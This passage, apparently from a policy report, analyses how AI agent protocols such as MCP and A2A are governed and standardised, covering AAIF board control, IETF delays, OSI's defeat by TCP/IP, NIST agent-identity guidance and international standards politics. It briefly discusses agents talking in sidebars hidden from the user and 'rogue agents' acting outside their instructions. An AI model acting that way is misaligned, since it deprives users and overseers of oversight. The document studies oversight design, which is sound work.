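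Agent protocols already develop through a mixture of this kind. MCP Apps, the extension for charts and forms, grew out of OpenAI's toolkit and a similar project by volunteers. OpenAI and Anthropic combined the two and launched the result in January 2026 as the first official MCP extension. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, David Nalley (2026), who chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon, credits the AAIF's neutral governance for this. That governance may have helped the two companies write the extension together, but OpenAI already supported MCP while Anthropic still owned it.

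### Consensus as a contest of waiting

Most standards committees work by consensus, which lets a determined minority delay a decision for a long time. Economists often model this as a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever holds out longest. The contest lasts longer when the winner has more to gain. In the example, if the winner earns €34m and the other company €18m, which doubles the gap without changing the total, the average number of meetings rises from 2.7 to 3.8.

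Holding out can help a committee choose the better design. In a later model, published in 2012, Farrell and Simcoe assume that each company knows more than its rivals about the quality of its own design. A company with a weak design has less to gain from winning, so it tends to give up sooner. Farrell and Simcoe find that letting a powerful third party, such as a large customer, listen to the committee and then decide usually works better than either having nobody to end the contest or choosing immediately at random.

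For a safety rule, how long a company holds out is a poor guide to quality. A payment company may resist an approval step because it is badly designed or because it would stop some profitable charges. Delay also harms the travellers who would benefit from the rule, but they take no part in the bargaining and cannot concede anything to end it.

### How commercial stakes slowed the IETF

The best measurement of these delays comes from the IETF. In *Standard Setting Committees*, a working version of an article published in 2012, Simcoe (2010) followed 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. The internet became more commercial over that period, and the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

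Simcoe measured the commercial stakes in each working group by the share of addresses on its email list that belonged to companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Companies may be drawn to technically difficult topics that would take longer anyway, so he couldn't simply compare this ratio with delay. As a control, he used documents that the IETF publishes as experiments or information, which it doesn't endorse as it does standards. Both kinds go through the same review, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that the IETF won't endorse.

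As the share of company addresses rose, standards slowed compared with the control documents. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days. The share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard. That is a large effect compared with the study's average of 774 days per standard.

Its exact size is less certain, because Simcoe's estimates ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point depending on the method, or between four months and a year for the same 30 points. Authors might give up on a controversial standard and publish it as an experiment instead, which would contaminate the control group. To allow for this, Simcoe used the number of capitalised key words, such as MUST, in a draft's first version as evidence of what its authors had originally intended. That method gave the highest estimate, so the headline figure may well be too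 low.

The slowdown was greatest in the areas closest to applications, where new standards were most likely to affect products. MCP and A2A are close to applications, and companies write nearly all of both. Standards with an author from a university or non-profit also took three to six months longer, relative to the control documents. Simcoe attributes this to these authors having less to trade. A large company can license a patent or drop its objection in another committee in return for support, but a university researcher who wants a safety rule usually can't offer anything similar.

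MCP's maintainers published the major July 2026 revision 20 months after the protocol's first release, less time than the average IETF standard in the study took to appear. But they are revising a specification they control, and don't need rival companies to reach consensus on a new one.

### Adding a safety rule to the bargain

The travel platform now wants a rule that every charge above a certain amount must wait for the traveller's approval. The rule would cost the payment company €2m. Suppose the companies are discussing the travel platform's format, and the platform refuses to separate the rule from it. The payment company can gain by accepting both, because it would earn €20m after paying for the rule, compared with €8m if the two companies go their own ways. On these figures it could accept a rule costing up to €14m, though it may hold out for several meetings first.

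If the platform proposes the rule a year after both companies have adopted the format, the payment company refuses, because it would earn €20m under the rule and already earns €22m without it. It can hold out indefinitely because the format keeps working. In a committee that requires consensus, a costly safety rule therefore has its best chance when it is part of the first agreement.

A single company that controls its own protocol has the opposite incentive, to add burdensome rules late. The best time to press for a rule therefore depends on who controls the protocol's text. MCP's small group of maintainers could still add a strict approval rule now, but a consensus committee with the same members would probably have missed its best chance to do so.

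Farrell and Simcoe observe that committees often agree on a partial standard, which specifies what the members accept and leaves the disputed parts to each vendor. This ends the deadlock in a way that suits every member. A dispute over a message format then leads only to some extra conversion software, but if the dispute is over an approval rule, the companies that objected can leave the approval step out. Optional safety features can result from this kind of bargain, as well as from engineers preferring a small core.

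Another of their remedies is to start work on a standard before companies commit to designs. But companies put little work into a standard before they expect to profit from it, so early efforts depend heavily on universities and government laboratories. For agent protocols, that early period was very short, if it existed at all.

### Choosing a friendly standards body

A company that dislikes one standards body can take its technology to another. In a 2006 paper on this "forum shopping", the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole model a standards body as a certifier whose approval helps persuade users to adopt a technology. In their model, the technology's owner picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users.

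Suppose a hotel adopts a protocol only if it expects to gain from it. Approval by a friendly body raises the hotel's estimate of that gain by €2 a day, while approval by a strict body raises it by €5 because the strict body rejects more bad designs. A safety rule that protects the hotel adds €3 but costs the protocol's owner money.

If the hotel initially expects to lose €1 a day from a strong protocol, approval by the friendly body is enough to persuade it, so the protocol's owner needs neither the strict body nor the safety rule. If the hotel expects to lose €7 a day from a weak protocol, either approval by the strict body alone or approval by the friendly body plus the safety rule would still leave it €2 a day short. The weak protocol's owner therefore has to accept both the strict body and the rule. As a result, friendly bodies and small concessions should tend to go together.

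Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested this prediction in 2007 by comparing the rules of many standards bodies, and found that bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them. These concessions concerned patents, such as the terms on which an owner must license its technology. The result doesn't necessarily apply to safety rules, because a patent concession directly benefits the companies that adopt the standard, whereas an approval rule may mainly benefit their customers.

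The prediction reverses for a strong protocol when its users need reassurance. After a widely reported fraud, the hotel might expect to lose €4 a day from the protocol it previously trusted. The friendly body's approval is then no longer enough. The protocol's owner can either add the safety rule or go to the strict body without it, and will choose whichever is cheaper. Pressure from worried users therefore produces a rule in some cases and only a more respected certificate in others.

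Only the worries of those who choose the protocol count, so travellers' fears would matter only if they led travellers to avoid the companies that use it.

Some users do seem to want reassurance. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed the Royal Bank of Canada as a new member in October, and its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said members were asking how agents authenticate and who is accountable for what they do. American Express and JPMorgan Chase had already joined in February. Banks have money at stake and experience with audits, so they are probably the most promising source of demand for rules on spending limits and records.

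### Who decides in the AAIF

The choice of forum for MCP fits the forum-shopping model well. By December 2025, Anthropic's main competitors supported MCP, so it had little need for a strict body's endorsement. Anthropic gave it to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others, under rules that leave the founders firmly in control. This is only one case, though, and a company might have made the same choice just to get quick decisions.

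Bucknall and colleagues examined those rules in detail. The AAIF's charter allows at most eight platinum members, which since the launch have been Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, which controls the budget, and one member of the technical committee. Gold members together elect one further board member but have no seat on the technical committee. Silver and associate members have no seat on either body.

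Membership grew from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 305 in October, but the number of platinum places did not change. Fewer than 3% of members now hold eight of the nine board seats. Fees do not explain this imbalance in seats. The Agentic AI Foundation lists platinum membership at $350,000 and gold at $200,000 for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. At those prices, the eight platinum members pay $2.8 million in total. The February and October announcements added at least 25 gold members, who together pay at least $5 million for a share in one seat.

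During the foundation's first three years, platinum members that contributed projects can also veto charter changes, new policies, additional projects and any increase in platinum places. Bucknall and colleagues identify these members as Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. If the three years run from the launch, the veto will last until December 2028.

The veto covers the foundation's own rules, but MCP's maintainers control the text of the protocol. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, hold ultimate authority over it, and six core maintainers make technical decisions under them. Only the lead maintainers may propose changes to this arrangement. Each of the current leaders works for one of the eight platinum companies, and one lead maintainer also chairs the AAIF's technical committee.

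OpenAI alone could block a charter amendment requiring every AAIF project to publish a safety review. Adding a mandatory requirement (a "MUST") to MCP's consent rules would instead need the agreement of MCP's maintainers. People who want stricter rules have to know whether to persuade the maintainers or those who decide on charter amendments.

Two other organisations provide a useful comparison. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), also part of the Linux Foundation, hosts Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across large numbers of computers.

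| | AAIF and MCP | IETF | CNCF and Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of top leaders | Eight companies appoint eight of nine board members | Ten randomly drawn participants appoint them | Member companies appoint or elect most; technical bodies and contributors fill four seats |
| Control of the technical work | Two lead maintainers, for life | Working groups reach rough consensus, and a steering group gives final approval | For Kubernetes, contributors elect seven people for two years |
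| Removal of leaders | No procedure for the community | 20 eligible participants can start a recall, which needs a three-quarters majority | Kubernetes contributors can replace them at elections |
| Top seats for new members | None while the eight places are full | No membership | No cap on platinum members |

The IETF has the most unusual of these arrangements. It randomly draws the members of its nominating committee, which serves for a year and fills most of the senior posts. Anyone who has attended three of the last five meetings can qualify. A company can't buy a place or be sure of winning one, but the draw includes only people who attend. If four-fifths of those eligible work for private companies, as four-fifths of participants did in 2001, a committee of ten will include eight company employees on average.

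Bucknall and colleagues also report criticisms of the IETF. Critics accuse companies of capturing it by paying employees to take part as individuals. The most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Some non-profit organisations also find the IETF's confrontational style hard to work with.

The CNCF is the fairer comparison, because it is also a Linux Foundation body that large technology companies pay for. Its gold members get one board seat for every five members and its silver members one for every ten, with a limit of three seats for each class. If the AAIF used the same formula, gold members would have three seats, silver members three, and technical bodies and elected contributors four in total. The eight platinum companies would then hold 8 of 18 seats and would need at least two other votes for a majority.

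The CNCF also has an advisory body reserved for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. A similar body at the AAIF could give a hotel company a say in how approvals work. The traveller would still not be represented unless a consumer group could join.

### Whether a small group will impose security

Other members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) can take part in its work in several ways. Its seven working groups are open to every membership tier and include groups on security, traceability, and risk and regulation. Nalley reports that one group is considering how agents can act autonomously while keeping a person involved. The foundation says members can chair working groups and propose new ones. The technical committee's meetings are recorded and open to observers.

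Under these arrangements, outsiders can write proposals but not adopt them. The working groups send their proposals to the governing board and the technical committee, which the platinum members control. The US standards agency NIST has joined as an associate member and the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, as a silver member, but neither has a seat on either body. The A2A Protocol project says its move into the AAIF protects it from the constraints of a single vendor and lets the community shape its future. The first claim is fair, but the community's influence depends a great deal on whether the eight platinum members act on its proposals.

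A better defence of concentrated control is that it can be good for security. Bucknall and colleagues take this argument seriously and acknowledge its tension with their criticism. Two lead maintainers can settle an argument in a week that might take a consensus committee two years. MCP's maintainers, for example, changed their recommended registration method within eight months.

But whoever can impose a safeguard can also refuse one. When OX Security asked for a safer default in MCP's official software kits, Anthropic declined. A critic who disagrees with the lead maintainers has no higher body to appeal to. Bucknall and colleagues point out that leaders could reject a security measure because it conflicts with their employer's interests, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing this authority.

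The eight companies probably have the same mixed incentives as the hotel. They include the largest sellers of AI models and cloud computing, and they would lose customers after a wave of break-ins through MCP, so they have good reason to impose rules on tokens and access quickly. They have less reason to require approval prompts, spending limits or records open to outsiders. Concentrated control is therefore reasonably likely to contain intruders, but much less likely to let users and auditors oversee the companies' own agents.

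Fast decisions don't require appointments that nobody can end. PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models that has its own foundation, also gives one lead maintainer the final say, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. The same rule would barely slow MCP's ordinary decisions. The AAIF could defend its three-year veto as a temporary measure for a young organisation, but that defence doesn't cover the lifetime appointments.

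Dissatisfied developers could copy MCP's code and start a rival version, but they would need large companies to support it, and most of the likely candidates already back MCP through the AAIF. Unlike independent developers, those companies have the resources to start a second forum without leaving the first.

### The Interoperable Context group

OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, announced a new group in a public letter dated 7 December 2026. The letter (Interoperable Context, 2026) calls for people to be able to carry their "context" from one AI agent to another, meaning information such as documents, instructions and preferences that makes an agent useful to a particular person or company. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026) describes the project as an effort to develop standards for sharing customers' information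 across agents.

Anthropic, Google and Amazon did not sign the letter. Of the four signatories, OpenAI and Microsoft hold platinum seats in the AAIF, while Nvidia and Notion do not. All eight platinum seats are taken, so Nvidia could not buy one now. The cap gives large companies without a seat a reason to build influence elsewhere, though nothing in the letter shows that this was Nvidia's motive.

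The letter reads more like a complement to the AAIF than a challenge. It names two AAIF projects as foundations to build on, MCP and AGENTS.md (a format for giving instructions to coding agents). The signatories promise to adopt and extend existing standards and to develop new ones together where none exist. The subject also differs, since MCP provides a connection through which an agent can fetch a document, while the new group is interested in whether a second agent can use the same document, instructions and skills.

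The promise to "extend" existing standards could start a rivalry. The letter does not mention the AAIF, and it invites companies to join a separate working group without explaining how that group will make decisions or who will own its specifications. Farrell and Simcoe note that separate forums work well when users want variety and converting between standards is easy. When network effects are strong, each camp may become more committed to its own design, as the backers of Blu-ray and HD-DVD did when they set up separate groups to promote their video discs.

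For now, the group is better described as a complement to the AAIF, because the signatories' own products rely on MCP and a split would hurt them too. The group's first new specification will be a good test of this. If the group hands it to the AAIF, where Anthropic and Google can help revise it, the two bodies will have divided the work. If the group keeps it and Anthropic publishes a competing format, companies will have to choose between incompatible designs, which the AAIF was supposed to prevent.

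The signatories have conceded rather little so far. The letter accepts that conversation histories, memories and personalisation may reasonably stay private within one agent or platform. There are sound privacy reasons for this, but these records are also the ones that make it hardest for a user to leave.

Portable context is also hard to contain. If the traveller in the Lisbon booking moves to a new assistant, the preferences file might include a passport number, and every agent that can read the file can pass the number on. The letter sets no rules on which agents may read shared context, how a user can withdraw it, or whether anyone must record where it went. The group has not yet written its first format, so it could still include such rules in the original agreement, when members who want the format have the most reason to accept them.

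## What formal standards bodies can do, and how fast

Anyone who doubts that eight companies will write strict rules for their own agents could turn to a formal standards body. The usual objection is that these bodies take years to finish a standard, while agent protocols change within months, so the market chooses before the standard arrives. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, companies have similarly told NIST that rarely updated frameworks will struggle to keep pace with increasingly autonomous systems.

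Formal bodies are slow, and the market has largely settled on MCP for connecting agents to tools. But a late standard may still have an effect. The defeat of OSI by TCP/IP, the best-known case behind the objection that formal bodies are too slow to matter, is partly evidence of this.

### How OSI lost to TCP/IP

TCP/IP is the pair of protocols that carries data across the internet. IP handles addresses and routing, and TCP delivers the data reliably and in order. Bucknall and colleagues date both specifications to September 1981. On 1 January 1983, the operators of ARPANET, the US defence research network that grew into the internet, permanently disabled its older protocol, leaving only TCP/IP.

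TCP/IP's main competitor in the 1980s was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which ISO developed with the committee now called the ITU-T, the ITU's standards arm. OSI had much stronger official support. The European Community, national post and telephone administrations, and large vendors including IBM endorsed it, and there were mandates to follow it in the US and Europe. Yet by the early 1990s, many ISO committees were coordinating their OSI work by email that ran over TCP/IP. The World Wide Web appeared in August 1991, and its rapid growth after 1993 made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace. The mandates faded, and OSI effectively disappeared as a working set of protocols.

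Slowness was only part of OSI's problem. ISO's national delegations negotiated a complete specification over several years and left implementation until afterwards, whereas the IETF required a working implementation with each proposal, so its engineers learned early which ideas worked. Accommodating the delegations' competing interests also made the ISO specification so complex that software from different makers was hard to connect, which was what the specification was meant to make possible. OSI had more time than a formal body would have today. Fourteen years passed between the TCP/IP specifications and the end of restrictions on commercial internet traffic in 1995.

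A mandate can fail if it covers too few organisations. In the earlier example of 100 adopters, suppose a government orders 20 to use protocol B while the other 80 use A. A newcomer that values B's design at €6,000 a year more than A's will still choose A, because A's 60 extra partners are worth €9,000 a year to it. Companies with that preference would join B voluntarily only if the mandate covered at least 31 of the 100. ARPANET's switch in 1983 was also compulsory, but its operators could turn the old protocol off, whereas TCP/IP kept running alongside OSI under the OSI mandates.

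Working TCP/IP software was produced quickly, but it was not safe. TCP/IP could not verify a message's stated source, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer. In November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers and showed how much the early internet relied on trust between its users.

One part of OSI, the X.509 format for digital certificates, did very well. These certificates are signed files that tie a name to a cryptographic key. Bucknall and colleagues call X.509 foundational to internet security, and NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* lists it among the existing standards that agent systems can build on. The format probably survived because it did something TCP/IP didn't and people could use it without the rest of OSI.

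One success from such a large project is weak evidence, but it suggests that formal bodies should write the parts that existing protocols lack. Neither MCP nor A2A includes a format for proving that a traveller approved a charge, for example, and if a formal body wrote a good one, developers could use it inside both. A formal body that designed a complete rival to the two protocols would probably repeat OSI's failure.

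### What the IETF and W3C are working on

The IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, have no official recognition from governments. But both follow open procedures, and the IETF already supplies much of what agent protocols run on, including HTTP and OAuth.

The IETF's work on communication between agents was at an early stage in January 2026. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF post, describes a side meeting in Montreal that its writer helped organise, with 125 people in the room and about as many online. The organisers had a rough outline for a possible working group but still had to write its proposed charter. Their open questions included how agents find one another, how to control what an agent does with a person's credentials, and how to keep people involved.

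According to the post, there is little need to standardise communication between a person and an agent, because each agent interacts in its own way. Rosenberg and Jennings also find no obvious need for new standards there, since chat, telephone and web technology already support it. That is reasonable engineering, but it leaves no standard for the step where the traveller in the Lisbon booking approves the price. A standard for messages between agents can define the evidence of approval that the hotel receives, but it cannot ensure that the travel program showed the traveller a clear question.

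Such a standard could still affect how much the traveller sees. Rosenberg and Jennings describe five ways for one agent to bring in another:

| Method | What happens in the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|
| Blind transfer | The traveller moves to the hotel's agent, and the travel program cannot see what follows |
| Supervised transfer | The travel program introduces the hotel's agent in a shared conversation and then leaves |
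| Sidebar | The two agents talk, and the traveller sees none of it |
| Conference | The traveller and both agents see every message |
| Passthrough | The travel program relays messages between the traveller and the hotel's agent, and may store them |

The travel company loses oversight after a blind transfer, and the traveller loses it during a sidebar. A standard could let agents compare prices in a sidebar but require them to bring in the traveller before agreeing on a charge. This would require human oversight, although the hotel would still have to trust the travel program to include a person.

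The draft could not impose such a rule. Rosenberg and Jennings intended it as an informational document, not a standard, and that version was due to expire on 22 April 2026. IETF drafts last at most six months unless someone updates them, and each carries a warning that it should be cited only as work in progress.

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two IETF working groups with narrower tasks. One of them, AI Preferences, is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, such as whether developers may train models on it. The group does not try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respected them. Like robots.txt, its standard will therefore guide well-behaved agents without restraining those that ignore it.

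The other group, Web Bot Auth, is working on cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. This matters when an agent uses the hotel's ordinary website to avoid its MCP server. If the agent signs its requests, the hotel can recognise it and limit what it does. But an agent that doesn't sign may look like a human visitor, and the hotel can't refuse every unsigned request without turning away most of its guests. The method therefore works best for agents that gain something by identifying themselves, such as permission to make bookings faster than a person could.

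Flanagan found less direct duplication between the AI work of the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. Most of these efforts each address one specific problem, so they are closer to X.509 than to OSI as a whole.

### What ISO, the ITU and the European bodies can add

Bucknall and colleagues report that the ITU has started to develop standards specifically for AI agents. ISO works on AI mainly through ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its standards up to mid-2026 did not focus on agents, although much of its work applies to them. ETSI and CEN-CENELEC write standards for Europe, and their importance for agents depends heavily on the legal effect EU law can give those standards.

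Formal standards bodies could be most useful for requirements that can't be verified from the messages agents exchange, such as keeping an activity log. A standard could specify how long the company must keep the log, who may inspect it, and how often the company must test whether its agents obey a stop command. An auditor could then check compliance on site, whichever protocol the hotel used.

Such a standard would also go out of date more slowly than a message format. A rule to keep records of every payment for two years, or to run an unannounced stop drill each quarter, would not have needed changing for any of MCP's revisions, so a long drafting process does less harm here. But a company can ignore the standard unless a customer, an insurer or a law requires an audit.

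### What NIST has published

NIST is a government agency, but on agents it has mostly issued guidance and supported standards that others write. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agents, which NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides into three pillars:

1. Help industry lead the development of agent standards, and support US leadership in international standards bodies.
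2. Support open-source agent protocols that their communities develop and maintain.
3. Advance research on the security and identity of agents.

None of the pillars requires companies to do anything. In the first two, NIST backs the kind of process that produced MCP, so the initiative is unlikely to create a government rival to MCP. NIST also promised research, guidelines and consultations, including listening sessions, starting in April, about what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI.

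| Date in 2026 | NIST output | Bearing on oversight or containment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | Asks how to handle delegation, approval and logs |
| 17 February | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Sets a programme of work |
| 27 August | Post on identity practices for agents | Advises narrow permissions and fewer, better approval requests |
| 15 September | Final guidelines on protecting tokens | Help organisations keep tokens away from attackers |
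| 27 October | Post on design tenets | Sets out principles for managing agents' identities |

None of these binds a company by itself, though a customer could write some of the advice into a contract.

The concept paper is the most detailed guide to what NIST may produce. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie that action to a person's approval, and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. They also ask how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. These are the right questions for oversight and containment. The planned result is a practice guide with example systems that NIST's laboratory builds from commercial products.

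The project's first stage would not cover the Lisbon booking. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control, and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Their list of standards to consider fits that scope, since it includes MCP but not A2A. NIST may later extend the project to public-facing agents. For now, its most detailed work covers settings where one company can already impose its own rules, not the harder problem of companies that don't control each other's agents.

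### Approval requests that people stop reading

NIST's August post identifies a problem with the simplest oversight rule, asking a person every time. Attackers sometimes send a user so many login requests that the user eventually approves one without looking. An agent that keeps asking for permission can create the same habit. Suppose the travel program asks the traveller 20 questions during a booking, and only one concerns the extra €20. A traveller who has learned to press "allow" will approve that one too, and the signed record will show that a named person agreed to the exact charge.

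A standard that required approval for every tool call could therefore make oversight worse, even if it produced better records. NIST suggests that there may be no standards for this problem yet. It points to "flight plans", in which a person authorises an agent's planned actions. The traveller might approve two nights in Lisbon, one hotel and at most €320, and the travel program would ask again only if it needed to depart from the plan. This works well if the payment server enforces those limits, but the agent can still break them if only its own software does.

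The post also describes several specifications that could help, and they fit the Lisbon booking quite closely:

| Need | Specification or project | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit a permission to one hotel and €320 | Rich Authorization Requests | More detailed permissions than broad labels allow |
| Narrow the permission when the hotel's agent hires a taxi agent | Transaction Tokens, still in development | A way to carry and reduce permissions along a chain of calls |
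| Stop a thief from using a stolen token | Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | A check that the sender holds a key tied to the token |
| Tie an agent to the traveller it represents | Work by FIDO, a group that writes login standards | Credentials for agents, at an early stage |

Like X.509, these are components. MCP's maintainers could use them without redesigning the protocol, and several of them let the payment server check a containment requirement. But nothing requires their use. If the server accepts a simpler token with no spending limit, a hotel that wants to avoid the limit can send that one.

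The August post described NIST's token guidance as a draft. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, apparently the same text. The August post had also promised principles for agent systems that last, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed up in October. Its tenets can influence engineers who want guidance, but auditors can't enforce them because they are only design tenets in a blog post.

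By December, NIST had also published guidance on rogue agents, meaning agents that act outside their instructions. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that this "playbook" leaves victims dangerously exposed. In the Lisbon booking, a plan that helped the hotel regain control of its agent would be of little use to the traveller if nobody told them about the wrongful charge.

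Security agencies have been more direct than NIST about containment. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), joined the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK in issuing guidance on adopting agents. According to TinyFish, a vendor, the guidance advises putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature. TechInformed reports, apparently from the same guidance, that operators should keep a registry of trusted agents, give each only its authorised role, make both sides of every call prove who they are, and refuse any agent missing from the registry.

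The registry rule is the strongest containment rule in this guidance because a server can check it on every call. It is straightforward to apply within one company, but between companies the hotel would have to refuse every travel program it had not registered, including honest ones, or rely on somebody else's list. The rule would remove much of the convenience of A2A's agent cards, which make it easy to deal with unfamiliar agents.

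### How much the delay matters

The best measure of an open standards body's speed is Simcoe's study of the IETF, in which the average standard took 774 days. At that speed, a working group that started on a standard for agents in November 2024, when Anthropic released MCP, would finish around the start of 2027. MCP's maintainers published four new versions in the meantime, in March 2025, mid-2025, November 2025 and July 2026. A group that started in January 2026, when the IETF's organisers were still planning a charter, would finish in March 2028.

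The data are from 1993 to 2003, so a group today could be faster, or slower because companies have so much at stake. Either way, an open body that started now could not choose the main protocol for tools before the market did.

Delay also makes a safety rule harder to adopt. If the registry of MCP servers kept adding entries at its summer 2026 rate, it would gain about 150,000 in 774 days, roughly six times its August total. Many of the servers' owners would then have to change working software to comply with a new rule, so they would have the same reason to resist it as the companies in the earlier bargaining example.

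But a standard can have effects before a standards body publishes it. Booth and colleagues point out that MCP's authorisation rules follow a draft of OAuth 2.1. MCP's safer way to register clients, which the IETF also took up, went from proposal to preferred method in about four months. Developers who adopt a draft risk having to rewrite their software if the final text differs, but for a safeguard, taking that risk is often better than waiting two years with nothing.

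Adoption may take longer than writing the standard. HTTPS needed about twenty years after publication to reach nearly all the pages that Chrome users open. If drafting had taken two years, halving that time would have shortened the 22-year wait by only one year. Proving identity in ways that quantum computers cannot break is a current example. The IETF's architecture board scheduled a workshop on it in Prague for 11 and 12 October 2026. According to its notice, specification work is no longer the only constraint.

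MCP could be different because a few large applications can update most of its clients quickly. If a safeguard took two years to draft and six months to spread, drafting would account for 80% of the wait. The complaint about slow standards is therefore stronger for rules that those applications can adopt at once than for rules that every hotel and taxi firm has to adopt separately.

### Approving a text that somebody else has finished

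A formal body can avoid much of the delay by voting on a consortium's finished text, a procedure known as a fast track. The fast track is a good reply to the claim that formal bodies always start too late, and it fits Biddle's observation that they often come last.

The encryption behind HTTPS is a useful precedent, although the IETF, which standardized it and now maintains it, is not a formal standards body. Unlike the committees that wrote OSI, the engineers started with a working design, an early version developed by Netscape. The standard still took about four years.

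The first problem with a fast track for MCP is that the specification keeps changing. If a formal body had begun a 12-month approval of the November 2025 version, it would have approved that version in November 2026, four months after MCP's maintainers replaced it with the July 2026 revision. The body could restart with each major version, but the latest revision came only eight months after the previous one. At that pace, a 12-month procedure would never finish before the next revision.

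A faster vote would produce a standard sooner but would not strengthen its safety rules. If the body approved MCP unchanged, authorisation would remain optional, and the consent principle would keep its lower-case "must", which does not make it a firm requirement. If the body instead made the principle a firm requirement, it would create a second version of MCP. Most developers would probably stay with the maintainers' version, because their partners already use it.

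The maintainers' cooperation therefore matters more than the speed of the vote. A formal body could offer them something they want, such as acceptance by cautious government buyers, in return for stricter rules on payments. It would have little to offer if those buyers had already accepted MCP without its approval.

A fast track looks more promising for a small component than for all of MCP. A payment company and a travel platform could agree on a signed record that names the traveller, the hotel, the amount and the time of approval. Once several companies had used it, a formal body could approve that format without tracking changes in how agents call tools. Any payment server could then request the same record, whether the booking came through MCP, A2A or the hotel's own website.

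## How states compete over standards

ISO's voting members are national standards bodies, one per country. Suppose American companies already use one version of the signed approval record and Chinese companies use another. Both countries would gain from a single worldwide version, but if ISO adopts one country's version, the other country's companies have to rewrite their software. Political scientists disagree about whether the outcome depends on national power, early access to the committee, or the size of the home market.

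### Power, early access or market size

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that power decides which point governments choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no country can do better unless another does worse. The American and Chinese versions of the record both lie on that frontier, so telling the two countries that agreement benefits everyone doesn't help them choose between the versions. Krasner's evidence came from disputes over such choices in broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). For frequencies and telecommunications, where no country could settle the dispute alone, governments agreed on international rules and changed them as national power shifted. They agreed on none for broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was unevenly distributed and governments disagreed on basic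 principles.

Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, instead credit the fit between a country's own standards system and the international body, an argument they first made in *Setting International Standards* (2003). ISO and its sister body for electrical goods, the IEC, produce about 80% of international product standards. Their committees settle a standard's scope before its details and don't normally reopen earlier decisions. To influence a standard, a company therefore has to hear about the project early, and its national delegation needs a single position. Most European countries have one national body that tells companies about new projects and works out that position. The United States has several hundred independent standards organisations, which compete with one another and share information about ISO's plans only with their own members.

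To test this, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in 2001 and 2002 in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The managers worked in five industries, including chemicals, steel and medical devices. About 32% replied, giving 1,385 responses.

| Survey result | US companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be international | 87% | 95% |
| Think standards should be international first and foremost | 52% | 93% |
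| Consider early involvement important or very important for influence | 73% | 79% |
| Usually know of a coming standard by the last stage at which they can change it | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body for help | 3.1% | 16.0% |

In a survey of American and European companies, American companies were 11.5 percentage points more likely than otherwise identical European ones to be rarely or never involved in an international standard. Only 0.2% of American companies often asked the Department of Commerce to step in, and only 1.6% of European companies often asked a ministry or agency. This is some evidence against the view that state power decides standards, although a government may help a company without being asked. The survey is also old, relies on managers' own accounts and doesn't cover the software industry.

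The comparison with finance is better evidence. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their later book in The Regulatory Review, reports that American interests tend to prevail in international accounting standards and European interests in product standards. The American system presents a unified position in finance but not in products. A country's overall power can't explain this difference, but its power in each field might, since American financial markets are also very large.

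Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the governments regulating the largest markets, then the United States and the European Union, determine the outcome of competition over standards. Companies want to sell in those markets and would rather follow one set of rules everywhere, so they apply the large market's rules abroad. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner calls agreement among these governments necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. He also distinguishes four outcomes, a classification that even the Internet Governance Project found useful in its hostile review, *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007).

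| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | The largest markets agree and most other countries accept | Technical coordination of the internet |
| Club standards | The largest markets agree but weaker countries resist | Rules against money laundering |
| Rival standards | The largest markets disagree and each has followers | Genetically modified food |
| Sham standards | The largest markets disagree and other countries' wishes vary widely | Rules on online content |

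A sham standard is a global agreement that nobody enforces. Governments may also prefer no agreement if the burden of changing their existing rules would outweigh the benefits of a common standard. Drezner's *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham* gives the example of electrical sockets. Travellers buy adapters because that costs far less than rewiring a country.

### What each theory predicts for agent protocols

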